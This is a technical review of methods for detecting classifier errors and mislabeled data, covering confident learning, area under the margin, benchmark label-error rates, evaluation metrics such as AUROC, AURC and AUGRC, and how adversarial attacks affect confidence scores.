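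The statistical method above can demonstrate a limit of 0.01. For one rule chosen in advance, 299 test cases without a miss would be enough to show it with 95% confidence. But for the most serious failures in aviation, Katz and colleagues cite guidance that allows a probability of no more than 10⁻⁹ per hour of operation. Demonstrating that by testing alone would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, so a certified threshold can only be one part of the safety argument for such a system.

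Aviation regulators have begun to write rules for machine learning, but these are not yet final. In 2022, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA)'s *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* required applicants for certification of aircraft that use neural networks to meet every applicable objective in the agency's guidance on machine learning. That guidance covers the reduction of safety risks, among other things. The condition itself includes no score, threshold or permitted error rate.

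In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the proposal sets general standards for systems that assist people or work with them, and that a second proposal will adapt these to particular areas of aviation. The public comment period ended in March 2026, but as of September the agency had not published its responses.

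EASA has extended its draft guidance to more automated systems. Ryan reports that in June 2026 it described operations in which the human user "may be either remotely present, or not present". In those operations there may be nobody to act on a flag, so the aircraft will need a fallback that works without a person.

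## Finding wrong labels in the dataset itself

The scores so far are for checking a label that a classifier has just given to a new input. In a stored dataset every input already has a label, so the score must measure how strongly the evidence contradicts that label. Suppose a network gives a scan a probability of 0.98 for "malignant". Almost any confidence rule would accept this prediction for a new scan, but if the dataset lists the scan as "benign", the same 0.98 is a strong reason to check the label. Some of the monitors described earlier leave misclassified training examples out of their reference sets, whereas a search for label errors starts with them.

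### Confident learning

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, use the classifier's probabilities to find label errors. Their method has four steps:

1. Split the dataset into parts, train a network on all but one, and compute class probabilities for the part left out. Repeat until every example has probabilities from a network that never saw its label. Otherwise the network might have memorized a wrong label and would agree with it.
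2. For each class, average the probability of that class over the examples that carry its label. This average is the class's threshold.
3. Find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold, and count the example as a member of the most probable one. If no class reaches its threshold, leave the example out of the count.
4. Flag every example counted in a class other than its stored label.

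Here is an invented dataset of eight scans.

| Scan | Stored label | P(benign) | P(malignant) | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | benign | 0.95 | 0.05 | benign |
| 2 | benign | 0.90 | 0.10 | benign |
| 3 | benign | 0.85 | 0.15 | benign |
| 4 | benign | 0.30 | 0.70 | **malignant** |
| 5 | malignant | 0.20 | 0.80 | malignant |
| 6 | malignant | 0.30 | 0.70 | malignant |
| 7 | malignant | 0.40 | 0.60 | malignant |
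| 8 | malignant | 0.70 | 0.30 | neither |

The threshold for "benign" is the average of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.30, which is 0.75. The threshold for "malignant" is 0.60. Scan 4 is labeled "benign", but the network gives "malignant" a probability of 0.70, which is above the threshold, so the method flags it. Scan 8 is labeled "malignant", and the network gives "benign" the same probability, but the method doesn't flag it because 0.70 is below the threshold for "benign". This network tends to give higher probabilities to "benign", so 0.70 is weaker evidence for that class.

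The counts also give an estimate of how many labels are wrong. Of the four scans labelled benign, three count as benign and one as malignant. All the counted scans labelled malignant count as malignant. Scaling each group back up to its full size of four gives an estimate of one label error in eight.

Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds the label errors exactly under certain conditions, even when every probability is somewhat off. One condition is that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. A photo of a leopard may be more likely to be labeled "jaguar" than "bathtub", but a blurred photo of a leopard must be no more likely to be labeled "jaguar" than a clear one. Real annotators are unlikely to meet that condition.

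### The area under the margin

A network usually learns the general pattern of a class before it memorizes the exceptions. Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, use this to find label errors during training. If a picture of a bird carries the label "dog", its own label pushes the network towards "dog", while all the correctly labelled birds push it towards "bird". The area under the margin (AUM) records this conflict. It is the logit of the stored label y minus the highest other logit, averaged over T passes through the training data:

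AUM = (1/T) Σₜ (z_y − maxₖ≠y zₖ)

Suppose the bird's margin over four passes is −4, −3, −1 and 1. Its AUM is −1.75, even though the network has memorized the wrong label by the end. A correctly labelled dog of a rare breed might have margins of −1, 1, 2 and 4, for an AUM of 1.5. Both final margins are above zero, so the final network's predictions match both labels and would not reveal the error.

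Zero is a poor threshold because, on one noisy dataset, up to 40% of the correctly labelled images had a negative AUM. Pleiss and colleagues instead move some training images into an invented extra class, so their labels are all wrong. They set the threshold at the 99th percentile of these images' AUMs and flag any other image at or below it. They then repeat the process with a different set of moved images, so that they can check the images moved the first time.

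*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) compared many such scores on image and tabular data, with both artificial and real label errors. No method was best in every case, but the most reliable one averaged the network's probabilities over all training passes and then took the margin. Holding examples out of training mostly brought no benefit, except in confident learning, so a team can often collect the scores during an ordinary training run.

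### Disagreement with nearest neighbours

A distance-based score is higher when more of the most similar examples carry a different label. If a scan is labelled "benign" and eight of its ten nearest neighbours, all about equally far away, are labelled "malignant", the suspicion score is 0.8.

In *Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header*, Schäfer, Kälber and colleagues (2026) compared this score with one based on uncertainty. They found the ten neighbours using feature vectors from a network trained on everyday photographs, and counted closer neighbours more heavily. The uncertainty score came from LipB-ViT, a vision transformer whose last layers draw their weights at random within limits. They ran it 50 times on each image and measured how much the probability of the predicted class varied.

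They changed between 1% and 15% of the labels in two medical and two industrial image collections. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged labels that are wrong, averaged over thresholds from strict to lenient. Flagging at random would score about the same as the share of wrong labels, so at most about 0.15.

| Score | Random label errors | Errors between similar classes |
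|---|---|---|
| Neighbour disagreement | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| Uncertainty | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Both combined | 0.88 | 0.55 |

The uncertainty score did badly because it is calculated without the stored label. If a clear image of a tumour is labelled "no tumour", the network may recognize the tumour every time, and its uncertainty is then low. The result therefore doesn't show that distance beats confidence in general. Schäfer and colleagues' comparison did not include confident learning, which also uses the network's probabilities but compares them with the label.

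For the similar-class errors, they picked images close to another class and gave them that class's label. Many of such an image's neighbours then have the label it was wrongly given. They chose these images with the same feature network that the neighbour score uses, which may make the test unusually hard for that score. The combined score did best on both kinds of error, but its lead of 0.04 to 0.05 is small compared with the variation between datasets and runs (a standard deviation of 0.14 to 0.25). The combined score also needs an advance estimate of the share of wrong labels.

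Retraining the feature network on the suspect dataset made the neighbour score about 14% worse on average, because the network learned the wrong labels along with the right ones.

*Adaptive Ensemble Selection for Noisy Labels on Tabular Data* (Ali, Kang and Seneviratne, 2026) tested eight detectors on eight tabular datasets, including medical records of genetic variants. Detectors based on a classifier's confidence in the stored label, including confident learning, generally did best. Neighbour disagreement performed moderately well. Two outlier detectors, which look for unusual rows and ignore the labels, were of little use on most datasets. This agrees with the result for uncertainty, since a wrong label doesn't make the input unusual.

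No detector was best on every table, so Ali and colleagues trained a small network to weight all eight according to each table's properties. On average, the weighted combination only matched confident learning. It did better on one of the genetic tables but worse on a table of chess positions, where confident learning was already strong and the weaker detectors reduced its influence.

### Random flips and real mistakes

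Researchers often test these detectors by changing labels at random, because that way they know which labels are wrong, but random changes are unusually easy to find. Suppose 40% of the birds in a ten-class dataset get a random wrong label. Each of the other nine classes receives only about 4% of the birds, and 60% keep the right label, so the network still learns clearly what a bird is. If all the wrong labels are "dog", however, the network learns that such pictures are birds 60% of the time and dogs 40% of the time, so a bird labelled "dog" hardly stands out.

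Pleiss and colleagues tested both situations on CIFAR-10. With 40% random label errors, removing the flagged images cut the retrained network's error rate from 43.3% to 12.5%. When the mislabeled images from each class all received the same wrong label, the error rate fell only from 43.7% to 41.3%. They consider this extreme case uncommon in practice, and the method still worked well with 20% label errors of this kind.

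Real annotators tend to confuse similar classes and repeat their mistakes. Ali and colleagues tried to imitate this by changing the labels that were least likely according to a simple classifier. In a table with two classes, these include labels that differ from the classifier's prediction, and changing one makes it match the prediction. The new error may then look less suspicious than the correct label did, so these errors could be harder to find than real annotation mistakes.

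A fairer test is to have people check the flags. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, ran confident learning on ten well-known datasets and showed flagged examples to five online workers each. The workers confirmed 51% of the flags on average, with 90% confirmed for a collection of sound clips and 20% for CIFAR-10 (54 of 275). *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also reports a mismatch on CIFAR-10 between the errors that confident learning finds and those that people recognize.

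The method also missed many errors. Experts reviewed about 1,900 ImageNet pictures and found a problem with 41% of the flagged labels and 16% of the unflagged ones. Only 11% of the pictures were flagged, so these rates imply that the method caught roughly a quarter of the problems. But in more than half of the unflagged pictures with problems, the stored label and another label both applied.

### Hard examples with correct labels

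Many false flags fall on unusual examples with correct labels. Northcutt and colleagues show a photo of an aeroplane taken from inside the cockpit and a close-up of one part of an old sewing machine. Few training images look like either one, so the network confidently predicts another class.

Correct labels in rare classes are especially likely to be flagged as wrong. If a dataset contains only four scans of a rare tumour, each has at most three neighbours with the same label. Among ten equally close neighbours, at least seven must have a different label, so a correct label gets a suspicion score of at least 0.7. A network is also unlikely to learn the class from so few examples. Confident learning helps somewhat because it sets a separate threshold for each class, which is lower for classes that usually get low probabilities.

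Deleting every flagged example can remove the cases that a safety-critical classifier most needs to learn. When Pleiss and colleagues ran an older filter on CIFAR-100, it discarded 27% of the training images, and the error rate rose from 33.0% to 38.2%. Their own method discarded 13% and lowered the error rate from 33.0% to 31.8%. That improvement is an average over all classes, so it could hide a loss in a rare one. Sending flagged examples to an annotator who knows the rare classes is safer than deleting them.

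### Error rates in well-known test sets

Northcutt and colleagues estimated these rates of label errors:

| Dataset | Wrong labels |
|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.54% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 2.90% |
| ImageNet | 5.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5.85% |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 10.12% |

The average label error rate across all ten datasets was 3.3%. These are minimum figures, because they include only errors that the algorithm flagged and the workers confirmed.

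A full re-annotation of ImageNet's validation set has since roughly doubled the estimated share of wrong labels. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had seven trained annotators label the prominent objects in each of the 50,000 images, with suggestions from several models. About 12% of the original labels were wrong. A third of the images showed objects from more than one class, and 3.8% showed no object from any of the 1,000 classes.

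Even these labels are open to dispute. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) compared them with an earlier re-annotation and found that the two agreed on whether the original label was right for only 86% of images. Guo counted 11.1% of the original labels as wrong according to the new annotation and 15.7% according to the earlier one. Labels can also be missing. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports that re-annotating Pascal VOC, a collection in which annotators are meant to mark every object, added 9.2% more objects to the validation images.

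Test sets made of difficult images can have a much higher rate of wrong labels. Guo ran 66 classifiers on the ImageNet validation images and found 1,892 that all of the classifiers got wrong according to the original labels. Of the images with a clear re-annotation, 61% had a wrong original label. In ImageNet-Hard, a published collection of images that an earlier model failed to classify, he found that 32% of the images taken from ImageNet had no correct label among the accepted answers.

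### What wrong test labels do to validation

A label error in the test set can distort the evaluation of a flagging rule in two ways. If the classifier is right and the stored label is wrong, the prediction counts as a misclassification, and if the rule correctly accepts it, that counts as a missed error. If the classifier makes the same mistake as the annotator, the prediction counts as correct, and if the rule correctly flags it, that counts as a false alarm.

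A few wrong labels are enough to matter. Take the earlier example of 10,000 inputs, in which the classifier misclassifies 100 and the rule flags 95 of those and 15% of the correct predictions. Suppose 50 test labels are wrong, about the rate in CIFAR-10, and the classifier is right on all 50. If the rule treats these inputs like any other correct prediction, the measured results change as follows:

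| Measure | True value | Measured value |
|---|---|---|
| Errors made by the classifier | 100 | 150 |
| Share of errors caught | 95% | 68% |
| Error rate among unflagged inputs | 0.06% | 0.56% |
| FPR95 | 15% | about 85% or more |

The FPR95 changes most because the threshold must now catch 95% of 150 recorded errors. Even if the rule flags all 100 real errors, it must also flag about 43 of the 50 correct predictions with wrong labels. Nothing distinguishes these from other correct predictions, so the rule must flag about 85% of the others too. Wrong labels account for a larger share of recorded errors when the classifier is more accurate.

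The second distortion is likely when the training and test labels come from the same process, because the classifier can learn the annotators' habits. Under the new labels, EVA-02, one of the most accurate models that Volkov and colleagues tested, was right on 91% of all images but only 36% of single-class images whose original label was wrong. These images may simply be hard, but some of its mistakes probably repeat the original label.

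Northcutt and colleagues found a similar pattern among 34 ImageNet models. On images whose labels the workers had corrected, the large network NASNet ranked first on the old labels and 29th on the new ones, while the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The researchers suggest that larger networks learn systematic label errors more closely. The choice of images may also have favoured ResNet-18, because they found the errors with a related network, ResNet-50, and counted a label as correctable only if workers agreed with that network's suggestion. On the full test set, correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking.

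Rechecking only the test images on which the classifier and the label disagree would correct the first distortion but leave the second. It could also only raise the classifier's measured accuracy, because correcting a label on these images can turn a recorded error into a success but not a success into an error. A team therefore also needs to recheck a random sample of the images on which the two agree, using annotators who can see neither the stored label nor the classifier's prediction.

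## Tests on natural errors

A team with trustworthy test labels can measure how well a flagging rule finds natural errors, but a poor choice of metric or source of test inputs can make a weak rule look strong.

### Where the test errors come from

Natural errors are usually found in a held-out test set, which comes from the same collection as the training data but isn't used in training. Testing on it shows how well a flagging rule performs while conditions stay the same, but not how well it would perform with a new scanner or a different mix of patients.

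Artificial corruptions, such as blur or noise, produce many more errors. They need no new labels, because a slightly blurred scan keeps its diagnosis, and a team can increase the corruption in steps to see where the rule starts to fail. But the result depends on which corruptions the test includes and in what proportions. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) points out that benchmarks often compute a single AUROC over a fixed mix of corruptions, which differs from the mix in images from a camera in use.

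The mix of images in a test set can determine which score has the higher AUROC. Suppose, as an invented example, that some test images are noisy and the rest foggy, and the classifier has the same error rate on both kinds. Score 1 has an AUROC of 0.90 for pairs of images of the same kind, but averages only 0.60 for mixed pairs because it rates every foggy image as suspicious. Score 2 has 0.85 for same-kind pairs and 0.80 for mixed pairs. If the images are half noisy and half foggy, half of all pairs are mixed, and Score 2 has the higher overall AUROC, 0.825 to 0.75, even though Score 1 is better on each kind of image separately. If 95% of the images are noisy, fewer than a tenth of the pairs are mixed, and Score 1 is higher, 0.872 to 0.845.

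Naturally shifted data, collected at another hospital or in another season, contain changes that nobody thought to simulate. But they need new labels, and each collection shows only one kind of shift. A team that combines several scores could fit the combination on half of the patients from the original hospital, then test it on the other half and on patients from another hospital. A drop in performance on the other half would suggest overfitting, and a further drop at the new hospital would suggest an effect of the change of hospital. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), an external validation study, compares two combined scores that differ in one component, so the difference in AUROC shows how much that component adds.

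A team can also add images that belong to none of the classifier's classes. Any label the classifier gives these images is wrong, so nobody has to check them. This tests whether a rule catches inputs that have no right answer, but not whether it catches errors on ordinary inputs. Ferreira and colleagues advise testing a monitor on every threat that the safety analysis identifies, because a monitor may detect errors well under one threat and poorly under another.

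### A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs

Researchers have often tested monitors only on whether they can tell unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Guérin and colleagues ran a large experiment to see whether such tests also reveal how well a monitor catches errors. They used three collections of familiar images, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and photographs of house numbers, and combined each with nine unfamiliar sets:

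- three sets of images from other classes
- three altered copies of its own test images (brightened, blurred and pixelated)
- three attacked copies, each made with a different standard attack

That gives 27 datasets. With two network designs, a DenseNet and a ResNet, there were 54 tests.

The analysis began with a hypothetical detector that flags every unfamiliar image and no familiar one. In the 18 tests with new classes, the median share of the classifier's errors that it caught was below 93%. All the errors it missed were on familiar images. It caught an even smaller share of the errors in the tests with altered and attacked images. Many of its flags in those tests were also false, because the classifier still labelled many of the images correctly.

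These figures follow from the accuracies given earlier. The network correctly labels 93.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images and 55.2% of brightened ones, so with 10,000 images of each kind, it makes 630 errors on the ordinary images and 4,480 on the bright ones. The perfect detector flags all the bright images and no ordinary ones. It therefore catches 4,480 of the 5,110 errors (88%), but 5,520 of its 10,000 flags are false, because the network labels those images correctly.

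The share of errors caught also depends heavily on how many images of new classes the test contains. If 10,000 of them replace the bright images, the perfect detector catches 10,000 of 10,630 errors, or 94%. If there are only 100, it catches 100 of 730, or 14%. A perfect detector would therefore help much less in a system that rarely receives such images than the median in the experiment suggests.

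Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors: MSP, energy, each of these two with an adjustment called ReAct, the Mahalanobis distance, and the box monitor of Henzinger and colleagues. Energy is −ln Σₖ exp(zₖ), which is high when all the logits are low. ReAct caps unusually large values in the feature vector before the network computes its logits. The monitors ranked differently depending on whether the target was errors or unfamiliar images. The box monitor caught the largest share of errors but not of unfamiliar images, and ReAct helped most clearly when the target was errors.

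The comparison favours the monitors that need a threshold, which is all of them except the box monitor. Guérin and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave the best F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that are correct. Finding those thresholds takes labelled test data, so these monitors would lose this advantage in use. The result for the perfect detector doesn't depend on a threshold.

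When the box monitor's boxes left out training images that the classifier got wrong, the average share of errors caught rose from 75% to 77%, and the share of flags that were correct stayed at about 68%.

Later evidence from different experiments supports the main conclusion. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) includes a benchmark that compares MSP with the maximum logit, which flags an input when its highest logit is low. The maximum logit did worse than MSP on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and on house numbers, but better on both when the test added images from new classes. Many developers still design monitors to catch unfamiliar inputs. Schotschneider and colleagues list 16 monitors with the events each one captures, and only three entries include ordinary mistakes by the network.

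### What AURC rewards

Jaeger and colleagues criticized researchers for testing different scores under different conditions, which hid how well simple scores did. They prefer AURC to AUROC as a measure because AURC also counts any extra errors that a method causes by retraining the classifier.

AURC therefore deliberately combines the classifier's accuracy with the quality of the ranking. Excess AURC subtracts the AURC of a perfect ranking and is meant to separate the two, but it still depends on accuracy. On a large test set, a score that ranks inputs at random has an AUROC of 0.5 whatever the classifier's accuracy, but its excess AURC is about 0.049 if the classifier is right 95% of the time and about 0.179 if it is right 80% of the time.

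Traub and colleagues identify a further problem, which is the weight that AURC gives to confident errors. Rank N inputs from least to most suspicious. An error at rank t raises the selective risk at every coverage that includes it, and adds this much to AURC:

(1/N) · (1/t + 1/(t+1) + … + 1/N)

With ten inputs, an error at rank 1 adds 0.293 and an error at rank 10 adds 0.010, so the first counts 29 times as much as the second.

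Their alternative, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC), divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all inputs instead of by the number accepted. An error at rank t then adds (N − t + 1)/N², so its weight falls in equal steps, from 0.10 at rank 1 to 0.01 at rank 10. (The appendix of the paper has −1 in place of +1, probably a misprint, since it would give the last error a negative weight.)

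Which detector is better can depend on which of the two measures is used. Suppose detectors A and B rank the same ten scans, three of which the classifier got wrong.

| | Detector A | Detector B | Random order, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks of the three errors | 1, 9, 10 | 4, 5, 6 | |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.667 | 0.429 | 0.500 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.324 | 0.259 | 0.300 |
| Excess AURC (lower is better) | 0.259 | 0.194 | 0.235 |
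| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.130 | 0.180 | 0.165 |

By AURC, B is better than a random order and A is worse. The reverse is true by AUROC and AUGRC. A's single confident error worsens its AURC by more than its other two errors can offset.

The better detector for a hospital depends on how many scans it can review. If it reviews the three most suspicious scans, A leaves one error among the unreviewed scans and B leaves all three errors. If it reviews seven, A still leaves one error and B leaves none. So the weighting in AURC makes some sense for a cautious system that accepts only its most confident predictions. Traub and colleagues suggest restricting AUGRC to the relevant range when a team knows which coverages it might use.

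On a large test set, AUGRC depends only on accuracy and AUROC:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · accuracy · (1 − accuracy) + ½ (1 − accuracy)²

A classifier with 95% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.80 has an AUGRC of 0.0108. One with 90% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.90 has an AUGRC of 0.0140, which is worse despite the better detector, because the classifier makes twice as many errors. If the classifier is fixed and a team is only choosing a score for it, AUGRC and AUROC always rank the candidate scores in the same order.

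The disagreement also occurs with real data. Traub and colleagues compared two methods on CIFAR-10. The first had a more accurate classifier and a better ranking, but the second scored better on AURC because a few of the first method's 446 errors were made with very high confidence. The images behind such errors were often ambiguous or wrongly labelled, so AURC can magnify the effect of wrong test labels. Across their benchmark of 13 scores on six datasets, replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five datasets.

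### Which scores lead

Jaeger and colleagues found MSP the best method overall. Traub and colleagues later used the same benchmark with their own measure, AUGRC. Besides small photographs, the benchmark includes camera-trap pictures of wild animals (iWildCam) and microscope images of lymph-node tissue (Camelyon). Camelyon has a second test set from a different hospital. The table gives some of the results as AUGRC multiplied by 1,000, where lower is better.

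| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, corrupted | iWildCam | Camelyon | Camelyon, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 4.93 | 54.6 | 187 | 48.0 | 8.13 | 91.3 |
| MSP with dropout | 4.56 | 53.1 | 176 | 42.8 | 5.64 | 95.1 |
| ConfidNet | 4.70 | 57.5 | 192 | 82.0 | 4.36 | 86.1 |
| Deep Gamblers with dropout | 4.75 | 52.5 | 175 | 43.9 | 3.47 | 149 |
| Maximum logit | 5.56 | 65.6 | 200 | 60.3 | 8.13 | 91.3 |

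"With dropout" means running the network several times with random units switched off, then taking the MSP of the averaged probabilities. This method improved on plain MSP in most settings, usually slightly, but it needs several runs per image. Deep Gamblers trains the classifier with an extra output for declining to answer.

The Camelyon columns show the risk of choosing a score by its performance on familiar data. On images from the familiar hospitals, the AUGRC of Deep Gamblers was less than half that of MSP, but at the new hospital it was much higher than that of MSP. Part of the difference may come from the classifier, because Deep Gamblers changes how it is trained and AUGRC also counts accuracy. The higher AUGRC still matters to a hospital choosing between complete systems, whatever the cause.

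No score is consistently best on medical benchmarks that cover more tasks, either. In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt et al. tested nine confidence scores on six medical image datasets without distribution shift. None of the advanced methods consistently beat a simple softmax baseline, and methods that improved calibration or detection of unfamiliar inputs didn't necessarily detect errors better. Kalita and Singh cite a large 2026 benchmark of images under realistic shifts, by Steinmetz, Frouin and colleagues, in which no single score was best across settings.

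*OpenMIBOOD*, a 2025 benchmark, tested 24 methods on 14 medical datasets and found that results from everyday photographs don't carry over to medical images. But it measured how well the methods detect unfamiliar inputs, so its ranking doesn't show which method would find the most errors.

A comparison on blood-smear images shows one reason why a more elaborate score can fall behind. *Evidential Uncertainty in Blood-Smear Image Classification* compares softmax with an evidential network, which estimates how much evidence it has for each class as well as the class probabilities. On clean images, softmax had the lowest AURC and the highest AUROC for errors. The evidential network's uncertainty, u, is low when the total evidence is large, even if the evidence is split between two classes. If the top probability is at least τ and there are K classes, then

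u ≤ K(1 − τ) / (K − 1)

With five classes and τ = 0.98, u is at most 0.025. But a low u doesn't guarantee a high top probability. Plentiful evidence divided equally between two diagnoses gives a low u and a top probability of only about 0.5, so a threshold on u alone would accept that prediction.

Ranking first on a benchmark may also mean very little. *Quantifying the reliability gap in cross-domain plant disease classification* tested four scores on a ResNet-50 under a shift from controlled to field photographs.

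| Score | AUROC for unknown classes | Error rate at 80% coverage | Error rate at 50% coverage | Coverage at a 10% target error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.583 | 64.3% | 59.4% | 0.29% |
| Entropy | 0.610 | 64.6% | 59.3% | 0.32% |
| Margin | 0.566 | 65.5% | 59.6% | 0.26% |
| Energy | 0.607 | 64.4% | 58.5% | 0.40% |

Entropy has the best AUROC, and energy has the lowest error rate at 50% coverage. But even after half of the images are flagged, the classifier gets most of the remaining images wrong, whichever score is used. To reach an error rate of 10%, the system would have to flag more than 99% of its inputs. It needs a better classifier, because changing the score gains almost nothing.

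### When simple confidence is hard to beat

MSP is hardest to outperform when the classifier is fixed, its inputs resemble the training data and no labelled errors from deployment are available. Many alternatives, such as entropy and the logit margin, are calculated from the same logits, so they add little information. Other scores add new information, but it may relate to something other than error, such as how unusual an image looks.

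The finding is weaker outside those conditions. Temperature scaling can considerably help a badly calibrated network, and a small network trained on labelled errors can do far better than MSP on similar data. Averaging over several runs or altered copies often helps a little. The maximum logit and energy can be better for unknown classes. Shin and Kim's CANARY usually improves on MSP under shift, but only slightly.

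The finding that no score consistently beats MSP only compares methods with one another, so it doesn't make MSP good enough for a safety-critical system. In the plant study, MSP did almost as well as the best score but was still close to useless. MSP is a sensible baseline, and papers proposing a new score should report how many more errors it catches than MSP for the same number of reviews.

### Gains that come from tuning

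Some reported gains over MSP may come from choosing settings with the test data. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a score that all have a true AUROC of 0.85, and chance shifts each measured value by about 0.02. If those shifts are independent, the best of the 20 will measure about 0.887 on average, a gain of nearly 0.04 that a new test set would not reproduce. Values measured on the same images tend to shift together, so the real effect is usually smaller, but published gains over MSP are often smaller than 0.04 too.

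A subtler form of tuning uses images that are not in the test set but come from the same kind of shift. The test looks fair because its images are new, even though the score has already been fitted to that shift. In Kalita and Singh's experiments, most of the gain from stability under noise vanished when the training data contained no noisy images. A gain that depends on noisy training images is useful to a team that knows its cameras will produce noise, but it is little evidence that the score will work under a shift the team hasn't foreseen.

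Shin and Kim avoided both problems by choosing every setting on ordinary images before testing on shifted ones. The Camelyon results show the drawback of this approach, since the score that did best on ordinary images did badly at the new hospital. It is safer to choose settings on one or more known shifts and keep a different shift, with its labels unused, for the final test. Comparing a tuned score with an untuned MSP is also unfair if temperature scaling on the same data would have improved MSP.

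### Too few errors to count

An accurate classifier makes few errors, so even a large test set may contain very little evidence about a flagging rule. If a classifier is right 99.8% of the time, a test on 10,000 inputs contains about 20 errors. Suppose the rule flags all 20. The bound used earlier to certify an error rate also gives an upper limit, U, on the miss rate:

(1 − U)²⁰ = 0.05, so U = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139

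The 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is 0 to 13.9%. A rule that misses one error in eight would pass this test about 7% of the time.

If the rule misses none of n errors, U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n when n is above about 30. The table shows how many inputs a team would need, on average, to find n errors.

| Errors, all flagged | Upper limit on the miss rate | Inputs needed at 99% accuracy | Inputs needed at 99.9% accuracy |
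|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 20 | 13.9% | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| 59 | 5.0% | 5,900 | 59,000 |
| 299 | 1.0% | 29,900 | 299,000 |

Here n has to be the number of errors. If a team instead finds no errors among 1,000 accepted inputs, it can say that fewer than 0.3% of accepted labels are wrong, but the rule may not be the reason. Even without flagging, a classifier that is 99.9% accurate would label 1,000 random inputs correctly 37% of the time.

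The shortage of errors also makes comparisons between scores imprecise. By a common approximation, a measured AUROC of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.05 with 20 errors and thousands of correct predictions, and about 0.01 with 446 errors. Comparing two scores on the same inputs is more precise, because an error that is unusually hard to detect tends to lower both AUROCs, but a difference of 0.005 based on 20 errors still doesn't justify changing a system.

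A team can collect errors faster by searching for hard cases, such as scans on which two classifiers disagree. But these errors will differ from those in ordinary use, and a rule may catch a larger or smaller share of them. The calculation above also assumes that errors are independent. Twenty misread scans of one patient with an implant are closer to one observation than to twenty, so a team should count patients as well as scans.

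## Tests on adversarial errors

Natural errors arise by chance, so a held-out test set gives a fair estimate of how often a flagging rule will miss one. An attacker searches for an input that the classifier gets wrong and, if they know the rule, one that the rule also accepts. Against an attacker, the average share of errors a rule catches matters less than whether the attacker can find one it misses.

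### How an attack changes each score

In the linear classifier described earlier, the input (3, 1) scores 8, and lowering both coordinates by t reduces the score by 7t. The table treats the score as the gap between two logits.

| Change to each coordinate | Score | MSP | Input margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0.9997 | 1.14 |
| 1.2 | −0.4 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| 3 | −13 | 0.999998 | 1.86 |

The change of 1.2 barely flips the label, so the changed input lies close to the boundary and is classified with low confidence. Either criterion would flag it. The change of 3 moves the input well past the boundary, so the classifier is more confident in the wrong label than it was in the right one, and the wrong label would take a larger change to flip.

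Attacks on real networks show the same contrast. *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of four attacks on two networks. MSP separated attacked images from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.96 for the two attacks that stop just past the boundary. For the two that go further, the AUROC was 0.50 to 0.56, hardly better than guessing. *Utilizing Network Features to Detect Erroneous Inputs* (Gorbett and Blanchard, 2020) reports that images from one of the stronger attacks had an average MSP of nearly 100%, while correctly classified ImageNet photographs averaged 80%.

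An attacker can also target a distance score by looking for a change that moves the input's feature vector in among those of the wrong class, where the input looks like an ordinary member. Gorbett and Blanchard expect such an attack to defeat their detector, which uses the feature vector. Another option is to look for a wrong label that stays the same under small changes to the input, although Kalita and Singh found that this made it harder to change labels at all.

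### Attacked or clean, wrong or right

Papers on adversarial errors report two tests that are easy to confuse. One measures how well a score separates attacked inputs from clean ones. The other measures how well the score separates wrong predictions from right ones when some inputs are attacked. The two tests are equivalent only if every attack succeeds and the classifier makes no errors on clean inputs.

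Suppose a test contains 1,000 clean scans and an attacked copy of each, and the classifier mislabels 50 of the clean scans and 600 of the copies. A perfect attack detector flags all 1,000 copies. It catches 600 of the 650 errors, but 400 of its flags are false because the classifier labeled those copies correctly, as happened with many attacked images in the experiment by Guérin and colleagues. A perfect error detector flags only the 650 mislabeled scans. If it were scored on detecting attacks, it would be penalized for missing 40% of them and raising false alarms on 5% of the clean scans.

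*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) measures how well wrong predictions can be told apart from right ones. One of its networks, trained to resist attacks, labelled 85.1% of clean images correctly and 51.6% under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. The AUROC for finding its errors was 0.868 on clean images and 0.975 under attack. But AUGRC, which also depends on how many errors there are, worsened from 0.028 to 0.123. With 48.4% of labels wrong, even a perfect ranking would give an AUGRC of 0.117, so a high AUROC under attack can accompany a large number of errors. AutoAttack's standard program returns the original image when it fails to change the label, which may have made the right predictions unusually easy to tell from the wrong ones.

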